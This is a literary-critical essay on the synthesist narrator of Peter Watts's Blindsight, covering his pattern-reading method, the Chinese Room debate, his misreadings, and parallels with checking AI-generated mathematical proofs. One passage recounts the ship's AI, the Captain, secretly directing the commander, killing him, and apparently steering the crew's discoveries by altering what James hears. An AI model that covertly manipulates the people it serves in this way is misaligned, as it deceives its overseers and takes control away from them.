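# Siri Keeton, the synthesist in Peter Watts's Blindsight: interpreting minds one cannot understand

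## How does Siri claim to translate what he does not understand?

Siri Keeton is the narrator of *Blindsight* (2006), a science fiction novel by Peter Watts about a small crew who travel far from Earth to investigate an alien presence. The crew's specialists have enhanced minds that ordinary people can't follow, so Siri goes with them as a synthesist, someone who turns the work of such minds into reports that ordinary people can use. He never explains his whole method at once, only parts of it, usually to someone who doubts him. Together, these explanations amount to three steps. He watches people, models how they behave, and turns the model into a report using rules he learned long ago and no longer notices.

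### Watching, modelling, reporting

Siri watches almost everything in a conversation except its subject. As the crew of the spaceship Theseus wake from years of hibernation, he treats every facial tic as a data point and gives pauses more weight than the words around them. He sees in the corner of a smile that Isaac Szpindel, the biologist, distrusts Amanda Bates, the soldier. He can tell from the flutter of an eyelash which personality has taken charge of Susan James, the linguist, who shares her brain with three others. He calls what he sees "topology", meaning the pattern in someone's behaviour as opposed to its meaning, a looser sense of the word than the mathematician's.

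Siri also watches how the crew affect one another. Bates suggests that he simplify somebody else, perhaps the commander, Jukka Sarasti, who is a vampire (in the novel, a revived species that preyed on humans and is far more intelligent than them). Siri answers that studying Sarasti without her would be like calculating acceleration while ignoring mass.

One of Siri's readings from before the voyage is simple enough to follow in full. His father telephones and hesitates before every line, though he is not a hesitant man. Siri makes a remark, counts nearly three seconds before the answer, and says that his father is on the Moon. "Close enough", his father admits. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, so the reasoning is sound and anyone could check it. Besides noticing the pause, Siri has to know how his father normally talks and how fast radio travels.

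How Siri models people is less clear. Chelsea, his girlfriend on Earth, asks how he keeps track of what must be millions of rules. He compares it to riding a bicycle and says that once you have learned the rules, you stop thinking about them and just imagine how your targets behave. He started learning as a child, after surgeons removed half his brain to stop his epilepsy. He worked out by observation how to act like the other children, who behaved that way without thinking.

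Siri then reports what he has read, and the novel is itself an example of such a report. Well into the book, he admits that the crew never really talked the way he has quoted them. They mix English, Hindi and Hadzane, a click language, and often drop speech for grunts and gestures. He has written down what they meant, at a level his audience can handle, for everyone except James, whom he trusts to speak for herself. *When Speech Is an Assault* (2019) points out that the crew have implants that can subtitle foreign speech, while the reader has only Siri. Sometimes he supplies most of the message. When the crew learn that alien machines are releasing organic compounds into a planet's atmosphere, Sarasti says only "Proteins", and Siri explains that he means the aliens' biochemistry may resemble ours, so they might eat us.

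### Eighty-two percent

The novel shows Siri's method most fully in orbit around Rorschach, the alien structure the crew have come to investigate. James and Siri both wonder why Sarasti called Robert Cunningham, Szpindel's replacement, to his quarters, and why Cunningham looked at James strangely afterwards. Siri checks the ship's logs and finds that someone opened James's medical file during the meeting. He goes through the file himself, and part of his brain settles on her raised level of oxytocin, a hormone that researchers associate with trust, as the probable reason for the meeting. He comes up with an 82 percent chance that James has become too trusting for Sarasti's liking, but says he has no idea how he knew that, and that he never does.

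Anyone aboard with access could check much of this chain, including the timestamp and the hormone level. But nobody can inspect the step from a hormone level to a probability, and the conclusion depends on that step. The figure also covers two minds, James's and Sarasti's, and Siri has told a friend that vampires are hard to read.

One could test Siri's figure of roughly 82 percent without knowing how he reached it, by checking whether about 82 in 100 of the judgements he gave that probability came true. A forecaster can pass this test without being able to explain any of his forecasts. But Watts gives only one forecast and no record of results, so the figure's precision is no reason to trust it. Siri says that people hire synthesists because the only alternative is to take a superior mind's word on faith, but here his clients would be taking Siri's word on faith.

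### Siri as a Chinese Room

Siri defends his trade with two claims. He tells Chelsea that patterns carry an intelligence of their own, apart from their meaning, and that if you manipulate the topology correctly the content "comes along for the ride". That is a claim about messages, that some ways of rearranging them leave their meaning intact. When Bates remarks that Siri works without grasping the content, he tells her, "Understanding the shapes is enough." This adds a claim about the translator, that someone who knows only the shapes can find one of those ways. A person could accept the first claim and reject the second, because the first doesn't establish that anyone could manipulate the topology "correctly" from the shapes alone.

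To Chelsea he also offers a comparison, the Chinese Room. The philosopher John Searle, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, published in 1980, imagined himself shut in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching one batch of symbols with another. The rules are formal, by which he means only that he can identify the symbols "entirely by their shapes". (Siri's answer to Bates is close to an echo.) By following the rules he hands out replies so good that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker. Searle's target was the view he called strong AI, that a computer understands language simply because it runs the right program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts the reasoning in three lines:

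1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Siri calls this a fallacy and gives the standard objection, the systems reply. The man is only one component of the room, and the whole room understands, including its rules and files, just as a whole brain understands English though no single neuron does. Chelsea answers that whatever the room understands, Siri himself still doesn't know the languages in his example, in which Cantonese goes in and German comes out. She is right, and the systems reply doesn't contradict her, since it starts from the premise that the man understands nothing.

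Searle also had an answer to the systems reply. If the man memorises the rules and the files and does all the work in his head, he can leave the room and chat in Chinese on the street. He is then the entire system, but he still doesn't understand Chinese.

Siri is much like that man, carrying his rules inside him and walking among the people he translates. Network Ecologies' *On Peter Watts' Blindsight* dates his condition to the childhood operation, after which he could process social languages but no longer experienced their meanings. He is worse off than Searle's man in one respect, because he applies his rules unconsciously and so can't account for the 82 percent. Searle's man follows his rules consciously and could recite the one that produced any given answer.

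Several later replies to Searle fit Siri better than the one he chose. Ned Block and David Cole argue that the man who memorises everything ends up more like two persons in one head, one speaking only English and the other only Chinese, rather than becoming the system himself. This leads to the virtual mind reply, in which the question is whether running the program creates any understanding, whoever it belongs to. Cole imagines questions such as "How tall are you?" The answers would not give Searle's height or express his opinions, so if anybody understands them, it is somebody else. Jack Copeland, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares this to the way parts of our brains solve equations that let us catch a cricket ball without our knowing anything about it. On that view, some part of Siri might understand Szpindel's biology even though the Siri who narrates does not.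 The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could be associated with someone's rule-following without affecting that person's own consciousness.

According to the robot reply, a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but giving it cameras, arms and wheels could let it connect words with things. Siri already has a sufficient body, but it has given him experience only of people, not of the alien metabolism that Szpindel's words are about. N. Katherine Hayles, in the National Humanities Center's *Distributing/Disturbing the Chinese Room*, widens the system further, counting the rule book, the baskets of symbols and even the slot in the door as parts of one extended mind. The room then knows Chinese "at least in a behavioral sense". On this view, Siri, the crew and the ship's records would understand together, as one system.

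These replies are all about where the understanding is, but Siri's audience on Earth has a simpler worry about whether the report is right. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are good, and they can be good because whoever wrote the rule book presumably knew Chinese. Siri had no rule book written by someone who understood the specialists. He worked out his own rules by watching the specialists, and even if the systems reply is correct, it can't show that he got those rules right.

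### The crew's test of Rorschach

The crew face a related puzzle when they have to judge whether Rorschach understands what it says. It greets them in fluent English picked up by listening to traffic between human ships. After four hours of conversation, James is impressed that its grammar nests clauses at least four levels deep. She tells Sarasti that they are not dealing with parrots, because whatever is talking knows the rules. Szpindel notices that it dodges questions and muddles its pronouns.

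James's personalities begin to test Rorschach with ambiguous sentences. Sascha, the bluntest of them, says that "our cousins lie about the family tree", which might describe dishonest relatives or relatives lounging around a trunk. She adds that "we do not like annoying cousins", which might mean cousins who annoy us or the act of annoying them. She counts three ambiguities in all. Rorschach replies that it would like to know about this tree. Bates takes that for a request for clarification, but Sascha calls it a follow-up question, because someone asking for clarification would have noticed the two readings. She tries again with a made-up word, and Rorschach remarks that she hasn't mentioned her father. Then she sends an obscene insult, cuts the channel, and tells her horrified colleagues that Rorschach has no idea what she is saying or what it is saying back. Szpindel calls it a Chinese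 Room. When contact resumes, Rorschach says hello as if nothing had happened, and Sascha takes that as confirmation.

The evidence is decent but falls short of proof. People often let ambiguities pass, and a speaker with something to hide may change the subject on purpose. It is harder to explain why anyone would ignore both the nonsense word and the insult. James says that Rorschach may well be intelligent, but that the crew are not talking to it in any meaningful sense.

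Szpindel's label, "Chinese Room", fits Rorschach less well than it seems to. The room in Searle's argument gives the answers that a Chinese speaker would give, so its output would include a question about which cousins you meant and an offended reply. A test made of trick sentences can only detect a poor rule book, so even if Rorschach had passed, James could not have concluded that it understood her.

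The crew then send a probe towards Rorschach's surface and ignore its warnings, and Rorschach starts swearing at them. It says that they evidently think nobody is there, that some high-priced consultant has told them not to worry, and that they take it for "nothing but a Chinese Room". It tells them that this is a mistake, that they are all now dead, and that it will take Susan first.

But the crew had used the phrase "Chinese Room" only among themselves, with the channel shut. Rorschach either overheard them or inferred from their conduct what they must believe, and it used the idea accurately, at a moment when the idea explained their behavior. A system that can't tell a question from an insult shouldn't be able to do that. Michelle, another of James's personalities, stands by the verdict. She says they have parsed the wording nineteen different ways, and that Rorschach is following a kind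 of flowchart that it drew up by observing human talk and that somehow called for threats. Szpindel adds that it used Susan's name because she had given it her name, but that doesn't explain how it came to mention the Chinese Room.

Perhaps Michelle is right and the rules are just better than the crew thought. The verdict that the speaker does not understand its words would still hold, but it would no longer be reassuring, because the crew was wrong to infer from it that the words were empty. In the notes at the end of the novel, Watts argues that a creature can track the intentions of others without self-awareness. Such a creature could work out what the crew will do, threaten them and carry out the threat without consciously meaning it. Bates seems to see this. When Siri asks whether she believes the threats are empty, she says only that nobody has fired on them yet, and he reads this as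 a no.

### Are the shapes enough?

Siri can agree with James that matching patterns is not the same as comprehending, because he never claims to comprehend. His position requires only that someone who matches patterns without comprehending can still pass on truths, which is certainly the case in some fields.

Formal proof is the clearest case in which someone can preserve content by following rules, without understanding it. One rule of logic allows anyone who has written "if A then B" and "A" to add "B". A clerk can apply it without knowing what A and B stand for, and if the starting lines are true, so is every line the clerk adds. Tables of logarithms work in a similar way. Since log(*ab*) = log *a* + log *b*, someone with a table can multiply two numbers by adding two others, without knowing what the numbers measure. In 1948 Alan Turing wrote a chess program for what he called a paper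 machine, a person following written steps, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this person need not even know that the game is chess. Siri counts proof assistants, the software that checks proofs line by line, among the ancestors of his profession, and they are the ancestors that best support his claim.

In each of these cases, unlike in Siri's work, someone who understood the subject established beforehand that the rules were safe. The rules for proofs and logarithms also preserve everything that matters to the result. For example, one can turn the sum of two logarithms back into the product.

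A synthesist flattens, which means reducing a complex result to a simpler one that the audience can grasp, and this loses some of the information. Siri describes squashing a tesseract, a four-dimensional cube, into two dimensions, and then praying that the twist has not broken anything load-bearing. Two simpler solids show the difficulty. If light shines straight down on a sphere of radius *r* and an upright cylinder of the same radius, each point (*x*, *y*, *z*) of either solid is projected onto the floor at (*x*, *y*), and both solids cast the same shadow, the disc *x*² + *y*² ≤ *r*². The projection discards height, which cannot be recovered from the shadow.

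Whether this matters depends on what you wanted to know. You can tell from the shadow whether the object will drop through a round hole in the floor, but not whether it will roll off a table. For that, you should have put the lamp at the side, where the cylinder casts a rectangle. The main objection to what Siri told Bates is that someone has to decide where to put the lamp, and it is hard to see how they could choose well without knowing something about the solid, or at least about what people intend to do with it.

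His own conduct supports the objection. Early in the mission he finds Szpindel studying a graph of the light that the planet's atmosphere absorbs. Siri can see peaks rise and fall over fifteen seconds, but his implants give him only wavelengths. He asks what the graph shows, and Szpindel tells him in plain words that the alien machines are dumping complex organic compounds. Siri asks whether that could mean life. Journalists work this way, and a good one understands a fair amount by the end of an interview.

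A reviewer at the weblog Steelypips, in *Watts, Peter* (2007), reports trouble believing that anyone could make advanced knowledge accessible to non-experts without understanding it himself. She lets it pass because the plot doesn't depend on it and because Siri has doubts too. He says he can recite the usual justifications in his sleep, but he still wonders whether the whole profession is a confidence trick in which the victims are in on it. Seliger, a blogger who loves the novel, is more forgiving and suggests that understanding surfaces without depth may be what a lot of us do for a living. Conference interpreters lend this some support, since they get through physics lectures they could never have written. But they know what the words mean in both languages, and a physicist in the audience can object when they make a mistake.

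The best defence of Siri is that he doesn't need to know what matters, because the specialists know and he can see it in how they behave. While James was talking to Rorschach, he saw a slight doubt appear in one of her personalities and spread to the others. He recognised where it was heading before she did, and when Szpindel finally said "Chinese Room", he thought only that it was about time. A synthesist who can see which results make an expert hesitate, and which ones she keeps returning to, can rely on her judgement about what to keep. He would have to understand experts and audiences, but could leave the work of understanding the aliens to James.

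This is a reasonable account of how the job might work, but it makes Siri's claim much more modest. James's face can show that she is troubled and how badly, but Siri needed the transcript to learn that the trouble was about cousins, and he could read the transcript because it was in English. He also inherits the mistakes of the people he reads. If James is wrong about Rorschach, he will be wrong too, even if he reads her perfectly.

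Readers cannot compare Siri's reports with the originals. The Steelypips reviewer observes that readers cannot tell whether he is any good at synthesis, since they have only his version. Watts explained the reason to Maclaughlin, who interviewed him about the novel. He said Siri was born of necessity, because if a writer can put the thoughts of enhanced minds into words that readers follow, those minds are obviously not that smart.

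## Where does the story show the method failing?

Later events in the novel show that several of Siri's readings are wrong. Some of his mistakes come from the people he reads and some from Siri himself. The worst begin when he becomes involved in the events he is observing.

### Outside the system

Siri senses that Bates resents him because his presence implies that Earth doesn't trust the specialists to speak for themselves. He tells her that the issue is location rather than trust, since nobody gets a good view of a system from the inside and he is outside it. She points out that he is interacting with her at that moment. He replies that he does so only as an observer, since he takes no part in research or decisions.

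Earlier in the same conversation, Siri had remarked that it must be hard for Sarasti to have so much intellect and so much aggression and make sure the right one wins. Bates said she thought synthesists weren't supposed to have opinions. "That wasn't mine," Siri said, meaning he was only voicing hers. He had raised a doubt about her commander and then treated her reaction as data. *Network Ecologies* calls Siri an "anti-specialist" and uses the novel to illustrate how ambiguous anyone's real position in a network can be.

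Sarasti soon makes Siri part of the system he is supposed to observe. When the crew prepare to enter Rorschach, Siri protests that he doesn't take part in field operations. Sarasti replies that Siri was a synthesist on Earth, but "Here you're mass." Siri takes this to mean that he is a decoy, a fourth body that gives an enemy one chance in four of aiming at someone less valuable. Over the next five trips he also proves useful as a spare pair of hands. He admits that his presence now contaminates every observation.

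Siri's most serious intrusion is a question he asks James after the crew capture two scramblers, the many-armed creatures that live in Rorschach. James can't get them to communicate, so Siri asks whether she has tried motivating them, and then wonders aloud about "negative reinforcement". When Sascha remarks that he has just made a suggestion, he says he is only listing what the crew have tried. Before long James, on Sarasti's orders, is burning the scramblers with microwaves to force them to talk to each other, and Siri remembers that he was the first to mention the idea. Sarasti may well have thought of it without him. But Siri told Bates that his analysis improves the more he learns, so he has to ask questions, and his questions can affect what the crew do.

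### Misreading the crew

Siri has trouble reading Sarasti because Sarasti isn't human. Near the end, Siri finds him surrounded by holograms of screaming faces and thinks he is seeing torture. Sarasti explains that the faces display statistics about Rorschach's growth. They have 113 dimensions, with skull diameter representing total mass and jaw length representing transparency to radiation. He uses faces because brains devote so much tissue to processing them, which ordinary graphs would waste. The software chooses expressions to suit the user, and Sarasti is "wired for hunting". Siri had learned what an agonised face means by watching humans, which didn't help him interpret Sarasti's display.

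Siri notices James's raised oxytocin but misinterprets it. He later thinks that Rorschach had planted a new personality in her head, among the tumours and lesions, and that the oxytocin was its only trace. During the final battle this personality seizes the bridge and fires the engines, apparently in panic, which sends the ship towards Rorschach. Siri had found it increasingly hard to tell which of James's personalities he was talking to, but by then he was having trouble with everyone. Her other personalities don't seem to have noticed the new one either.

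Cunningham, the replacement biologist, knows that Siri is reading him and hates it. When Siri asks what his problem is, he answers, "Processing without comprehension. That's what you do, isn't it?" He says that if Siri comprehended anything, he would see how pointless it is to keep writing home when a message takes seven months each way. He adds that he doesn't like being played, and that playing people is Siri's job.

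Siri has a more technical explanation for why he can't read Cunningham. Cunningham gave up half his neocortex so that he could sense through laboratory instruments, and much of his behaviour is now in machines that Siri never thought to watch. When Sarasti orders the crew to shut down their implants, Cunningham has only his own body left and Siri can suddenly read him, which is good evidence for the theory. But Szpindel had similar alterations, and Siri had read him easily. Siri eventually decides that Szpindel may have seen through him and let Siri read him because he liked him. If so, some of Siri's success came from other people's goodwill.

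Siri and Cunningham argue again late in the voyage. Siri insists that he only observes people and doesn't play them. Cunningham says some might call that surveillance, since people don't expect anyone to read their minds from every twitch of an eyeball. He calls Siri a shapeshifter who shows each of them a different face. When Siri says he never manipulates the variables, Cunningham replies that he is manipulating more than variables. Cunningham is right, because Siri tells the reader that he customises each word so that nobody feels used.

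Siri has a good answer to the rest of Cunningham's criticism. He says you don't have to feel a motive to deduce it, and people who trust their empathy may only be sensing their own feelings. Instead of replying, Cunningham asks about the many-armed phantoms Siri saw aboard the ship before anyone had met a scrambler. Siri had mentioned them to Szpindel, who blamed Rorschach's magnetic fields. "Even now, you don't know what you know," Cunningham tells him. He thinks part of Siri's brain had worked out the creatures' shape from Rorschach's architecture and could only pass it on as a hallucination.

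Cunningham's reproach is odd because it credits Siri with an inference that none of the specialists had made. If Cunningham is right, Siri reached a correct answer through his unconscious rules but couldn't use it, because he couldn't tell it from a symptom.

Siri is most confident in his reading of Bates. After Sarasti overrules her objections to breaking into Rorschach, Siri imagines himself in her place and concludes that she is starting to consider a change of command, even if she isn't quite ready to admit it to herself. That qualification makes his reading very hard to refute, since any denial from her would fit it. In the final battle, one of her robots drives a spike into Sarasti's skull, and Siri thinks he had predicted it. But Bates tells him that the robot went rogue and that she could barely get it to self-destruct.

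Sarasti had already told Siri that Bates was not planning a mutiny, and that he could ask her. He said Siri believed that synthesists have no opinions of their own, so whenever Siri felt one he assigned it to somebody else. The contempt Siri saw in the crew was partly his own. "Half of us is you," Sarasti said, just after telling him a vampire folk tale about a laser that looks for darkness, finds that everything it points at is brightly lit, and decides that darkness doesn't exist.

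Sarasti had an obvious interest in denying that his officers wanted him gone. But Bates, whom Siri never asked about a mutiny, does nothing in her last hour that resembles one. She stays behind to hold off the scramblers while Siri escapes.

### Chelsea

Siri often reads Chelsea correctly, but it doesn't help him. She adjusts people's brains for a living, and she offers to adjust his to make him happier. He tells her that she wants him "customized", that every relationship is a competition, and that her affection is a strategy she can't see because evolution made it feel natural. She calls him a reptile. He notes, "Mission accomplished", though he had only wanted her to back off a little.

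In *Autistic Book Party, Episode 23*, Ada Hoffmann (2016) finds it remarkable that Siri, who supposedly knows so much about how people interact, can't grasp that a lover might want tenderness. His friend Robert Paglino makes much the same point when he tells Siri that Chelsea wants to hear that he loves her, but also wants it to be true.

When Chelsea ends the relationship, Siri thinks he saw it coming before she did. He had said nothing for fear of giving her an opening. She tells him that he used to know exactly what to say, and that the problem is less that he doesn't mean what he says than that he doesn't know what it means. He thinks of begging her to stay but keeps quiet.

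About two years later, terrorists release an engineered infection that turns her muscles and joints to bone. She leaves him a voice-only message, and he can tell from the harmonics in her voice that she is dying. He doesn't call back because he doesn't know how to say goodbye. He spends hours searching through last words, suicide negotiations, the flight recorders of doomed ships and deathbed scenes from fiction. He says all of it is relevant but none of it is her. In her last call she lets him see what has happened to her and asks him to talk to her. He says he wanted to more than anything, but "just couldn't find an algorithm that fit".

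Siri understood Chelsea's message perfectly, and almost any reply would have done. But he treated her call as a problem with a correct answer, and she died while he was looking for it. Because he was trying to answer, it would be too simple to say that he didn't care.

### Sarasti's attack

Sarasti calls Siri to his quarters as "official observer". On a screen, the two captive scramblers are solving familiar puzzles as well as ever, while microwaves burn them and oxygen, which is poisonous to them, leaks into their pens. Siri asks whether this is an execution, and does nothing. Sarasti points at the screen, and when Siri turns to look, Sarasti drives a blade through Siri's hand and splits it down to the heel of the palm. Something sears Siri's back, and as he flees he sees one of Bates's robots aiming at him.

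Sarasti lectures Siri while chasing him through the ship. He says that a creature conscious of pain becomes obsessed with it and misses other threats, and that "An automaton could do better." He believes that the scramblers are highly intelligent but not conscious. Bates tries to stop him, and he bats her aside. James shouts that this wasn't the plan and asks Sarasti if this is what he meant by "preconditioning". Siri loses his ability to read anyone, and sees the crew as moving meat that makes noises. Then he hears a voice telling him to get out of his room, stop transposing and rotating things, and for once understand something.

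James later tells Siri that Sarasti had ordered the crew not to discuss consciousness with him, saying that Siri would resist the idea unless they handled it properly. None of them knew that Sarasti would use violence. She thinks he probably did it to win an argument, but she adds, "He's not trying to convince you, Siri." Siri realises that Sarasti was making his case to Earth through him. James also admits that during the attack she thought Siri must have been trying to protect the scramblers, although he had only watched.

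Sarasti confirms the purpose before the last battle. He says Siri's method was good enough if he only had to transmit, but "Now you have to convince. You have to believe." A drone could carry the data home, but it couldn't overcome people's denials. Sarasti says that people explain away evidence of genocide or a warming climate as long as it arrives in small amounts, and that Siri is the worst of them, so the truth had to overwhelm him. Siri protests that he would have seen through the plan if Sarasti hadn't made him get involved. Sarasti agrees that Siri might even have read it directly from him, which seems to be one reason Sarasti kept out of sight. Sending Siri into Rorschach gave Sarasti a decoy and also impaired the one observer aboard who might have exposed him.

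A messenger who believes his message can still deliver it accurately. The trouble is with how Siri came to believe it. Earth would want to compare two probabilities, the chance that Siri would end up convinced if Sarasti was right and the chance that he would end up convinced if Sarasti was wrong:

P(convinced | right) / P(convinced | wrong)

Siri's conviction is good evidence for the theory only if he was much more likely to be convinced of it if it were true than if it were false. If the two probabilities are close, his conviction gives Earth almost no evidence, however sincere he is. Sarasti hid the crew's debate from Siri, maimed him, and left him alone in the dark with the ship's library and his colleagues' conversations to listen to. This treatment would probably have convinced him of a false theory too.

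Siri does end up with one argument others could check. James had asked a captive scrambler to name the objects in a window, and it listed a polyhedron, a star and Rorschach but left out the scrambler. She thought the dying animal had made a mistake. Siri suggests that it thought she was asking what it was aware of, and that it was not aware of itself. The evidence is thin, since the scrambler answered correctly on its second try, but people on Earth could examine the exchange without taking Siri's word for it. Siri reached this idea by asking what an answer meant, which he had told Bates he didn't need to do.

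### Sarasti or the Captain?

During the last battle Sarasti goes into convulsions, and the robot kills him. A little later his corpse puts a hand on Siri's shoulder. The Captain, the AI that runs the ship, is moving the body through the socket where a cable used to join Sarasti's brainstem to the ship. When Siri asks why it killed Sarasti, it types on a handheld keypad that he was having a seizure and it couldn't control him. Siri asks whether Sarasti ever decided anything, or whether the Captain had been giving the orders all along. It replies that the crew dislike orders from machines and are "happier ths way."

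The reply gives a reason for the arrangement but doesn't answer the question. The Captain could have dictated Sarasti's every word or left him alone most of the time. Siri says only that the two formed some kind of hybrid. Either way, he had spent the voyage trying to read a vampire's motives when some of them may have been the ship's.

Siri also comes to suspect that the Captain steered the specialists. James was the first of the crew to hear the captive scramblers tapping messages to each other. Siri now thinks the ship had already heard them and turned up the volume on her feed so that she would believe the discovery was hers. At the time, he told Bates it was odd that the ship had missed the tapping, and he accepted her explanation that part of its computer was switched off. If he is right, even a perfect reading of James would have passed on what the Captain wanted her to notice, and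 the Captain, a far smarter mind, could have used him without lying to him.

### Taking the narrator's word for it

Because Siri reconstructed the crew's dialogue, it includes his mistakes about them. When Bates says that one of James's arguments makes sense, Siri immediately adds that Bates doesn't believe it. Both her words and that comment come from Siri, who wrongly expected her to mutiny. James is the only person he trusts to speak for herself, and he failed to notice her hidden personality.

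Siri also qualifies the novel's main argument against consciousness, which he heard during the attack. He introduces it by saying, "I can only tell you what I heard", and he was hardly in a state to record it accurately. In the middle of Chelsea's last call, there is a stray sentence stating that "details from several deaths have been combined for dramatic purposes". It probably comes from one of the films he had been searching, but it might describe his own account of the call.

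Siri reports Bates's denial and Sarasti's correction in full, and he isn't trying to hide his mistakes. But readers can only catch the errors that a later event exposes. On the last page he says he doesn't know whether there is such a thing as a reliable narrator.

*Echopraxia* (2014), the sequel, gives another reason to doubt Siri's voice. According to SuperSummary, Siri's father, Jim Moore, claims to hear his son in faint transmissions from the Oort Cloud, the distant shell of comets where the first book takes place. Rakshi Sengupta, the pilot of his ship, suspects the signal isn't human. Moore is a poor judge of this because he badly wants his son back.

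The sequel also has a religious order, the Bicamerals, whose minds need interpreters. Matt Hilliard explains in Strange Horizons that they have altered their brains so much that they can reach outsiders only through people modified into synthesists like Siri. Their followers have to hope that each strange thing they do is part of a larger plan. One character asks how long you would go on talking to capuchin monkeys. Hilliard complains that readers never see the Bicamerals reason, and so have little cause to share this faith unless they already accept that the order is superior. But the Bicamerals have won many Nobel prizes, which suggests that outsiders, unlike Siri's clients, could check some of the results without following how the order got them.

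### Was the method sound after all?

Hoffmann thinks the book handles Siri's way of reading people well. Many autistic people learn to interpret others by rote, and Hoffmann welcomes a novel in which such methods can be highly effective without intuitive understanding. (Hoffmann argues that Siri himself is not autistic, since the book gives his surgery as the cause of his condition.) On this reading, doubts arise late in the story because nobody can ever be sure what other people are thinking and because Siri falls into wishful thinking and projection as he gets personally involved, not because his brain is unusual.

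Hoffmann also rejects a theory that Siri starts out as a philosophical zombie, someone who acts like a normal person but has no consciousness, and that the attack makes him conscious. A book narrated by a zombie pretending to be conscious would be no different from one narrated by a conscious man. The theory also isn't needed to explain Siri's errors, because conscious people often project their feelings onto their colleagues.

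Paglino, who has known Siri since childhood, makes a comparison that supports Hoffmann. Some people lose the sense of where their limbs are and learn to walk by watching their legs. They get good at it, but they fall over if distracted in mid-step. Paglino says Siri has reinvented empathy in the same way, and that his version is in some respects better than the original. The comparison is a fair prediction of what happens once Sarasti sends Siri into Rorschach.

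Involvement explains Siri's mistake about Bates very well, and probably much of what went wrong with Chelsea. It doesn't explain why Siri couldn't read Cunningham even in training on Earth, before he had any part in the crew's work. Detachment also wouldn't have helped him recognize that the screaming faces were a graph. And a synthesist on a ship like Theseus can't stay uninvolved, because he has to question the people he lives with and take orders from one of them.

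## How does the synthesist compare with attempts to interpret advanced AI?

The people who build AI now describe a problem much like the one Siri is employed to solve. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), recalls a night in 2023 when early results persuaded him that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. He titles the first part of the essay "Intellect we don't fully understand".

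Watts's essay on AI for The Atlantic, *Conscious AI Is the Second-Scariest Kind*, opens with the remark that everyone knows AIs are dangerous, while fewer people admit that they are intelligent and fewer still that they might be conscious. That is the novel's argument about consciousness, and it has little to do with translators.

Two commentators have also connected the novel to AI, with AI in the role of the alien. According to ForkLog's *Consciousness Is an Atavism*, the novel's thesis that intelligence can work without consciousness neatly describes generative AI. The reviewer in Classics of Science Fiction's *BLINDSIGHT by Peter Watts* wonders whether Watts would have explained Rorschach's English by making the aliens a large language model if he had written the book in 2026. Asking who plays Siri's part extends the novel, so the answers shouldn't be attributed to Watts.

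### Checking a proof that nobody has understood

Siri thinks that without synthesists people could only take a greater mind's conclusions on faith. This is no longer true of mathematical conclusions. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by an unreleased model, one of which proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains the rough idea that a problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even to approximate poorly.

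In a unique game, you give each variable a value from a fixed, finite list. Each constraint links two variables, and once you have chosen a value for one of them, exactly one value of the other will satisfy it. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) summarises the theorem. Take any fixed ε and δ between 0 and ½. There is an efficient procedure that turns 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a unique game with these properties:

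- If the logic problem has a solution, some assignment satisfies at least 1 − ε of the constraints.
- If it has no solution, no assignment satisfies more than δ of them.

If both numbers are 0.01, anyone who could quickly tell the games that are 99 percent satisfiable from those that are at most 1 percent satisfiable could also quickly solve 3SAT, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

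The proof is much harder to explain. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of OpenAI's proofs so far. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She told him that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and called its central construction "alien craziness". She asked Astra, an OpenAI model, what one component of the proof was supposed to achieve, and it assembled an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. Astra did for her what Siri does for his clients, but she was better able to judge the answer than most of them are, because she knew what a reasonable one would look like and had the original in front of her.

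Mathematicians could still have good grounds for accepting the theorem, because OpenAI also supplied a proof in Lean, a proof assistant. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean certifies that a particular formal statement follows from the given axioms and definitions. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the aim as removing the role of expertise and persuasion. Sarasti maimed Siri because he thought the truth needed a convinced messenger, but a formal proof can be checked without one.

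In mathematics, checking a proof without understanding it can even catch errors missed by people who did understand it. When the startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a result that no human had fully understood, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. After OpenAI's release, authors withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had a Lean proof.

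People still have to decide whether the formal statement matches what they meant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena. He writes in Lean that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, but it is false and so cannot be proved.

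A true statement weaker than the advertised one is more likely to mislead, because it can have a valid proof. Buzzard counts 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't contain the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries.

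Five physicists had the same difficulty when they reviewed OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues report that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The proof checker Lean could not have detected that the first version was too weak, because that depends on what physicists mean by "Yang–Mills theory".

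Sometimes even a theorem's statement is too long to read comfortably. The definitions behind Axiom's classification theorem run to about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it, presumably because a wrong definition would tend to make the theorem false.

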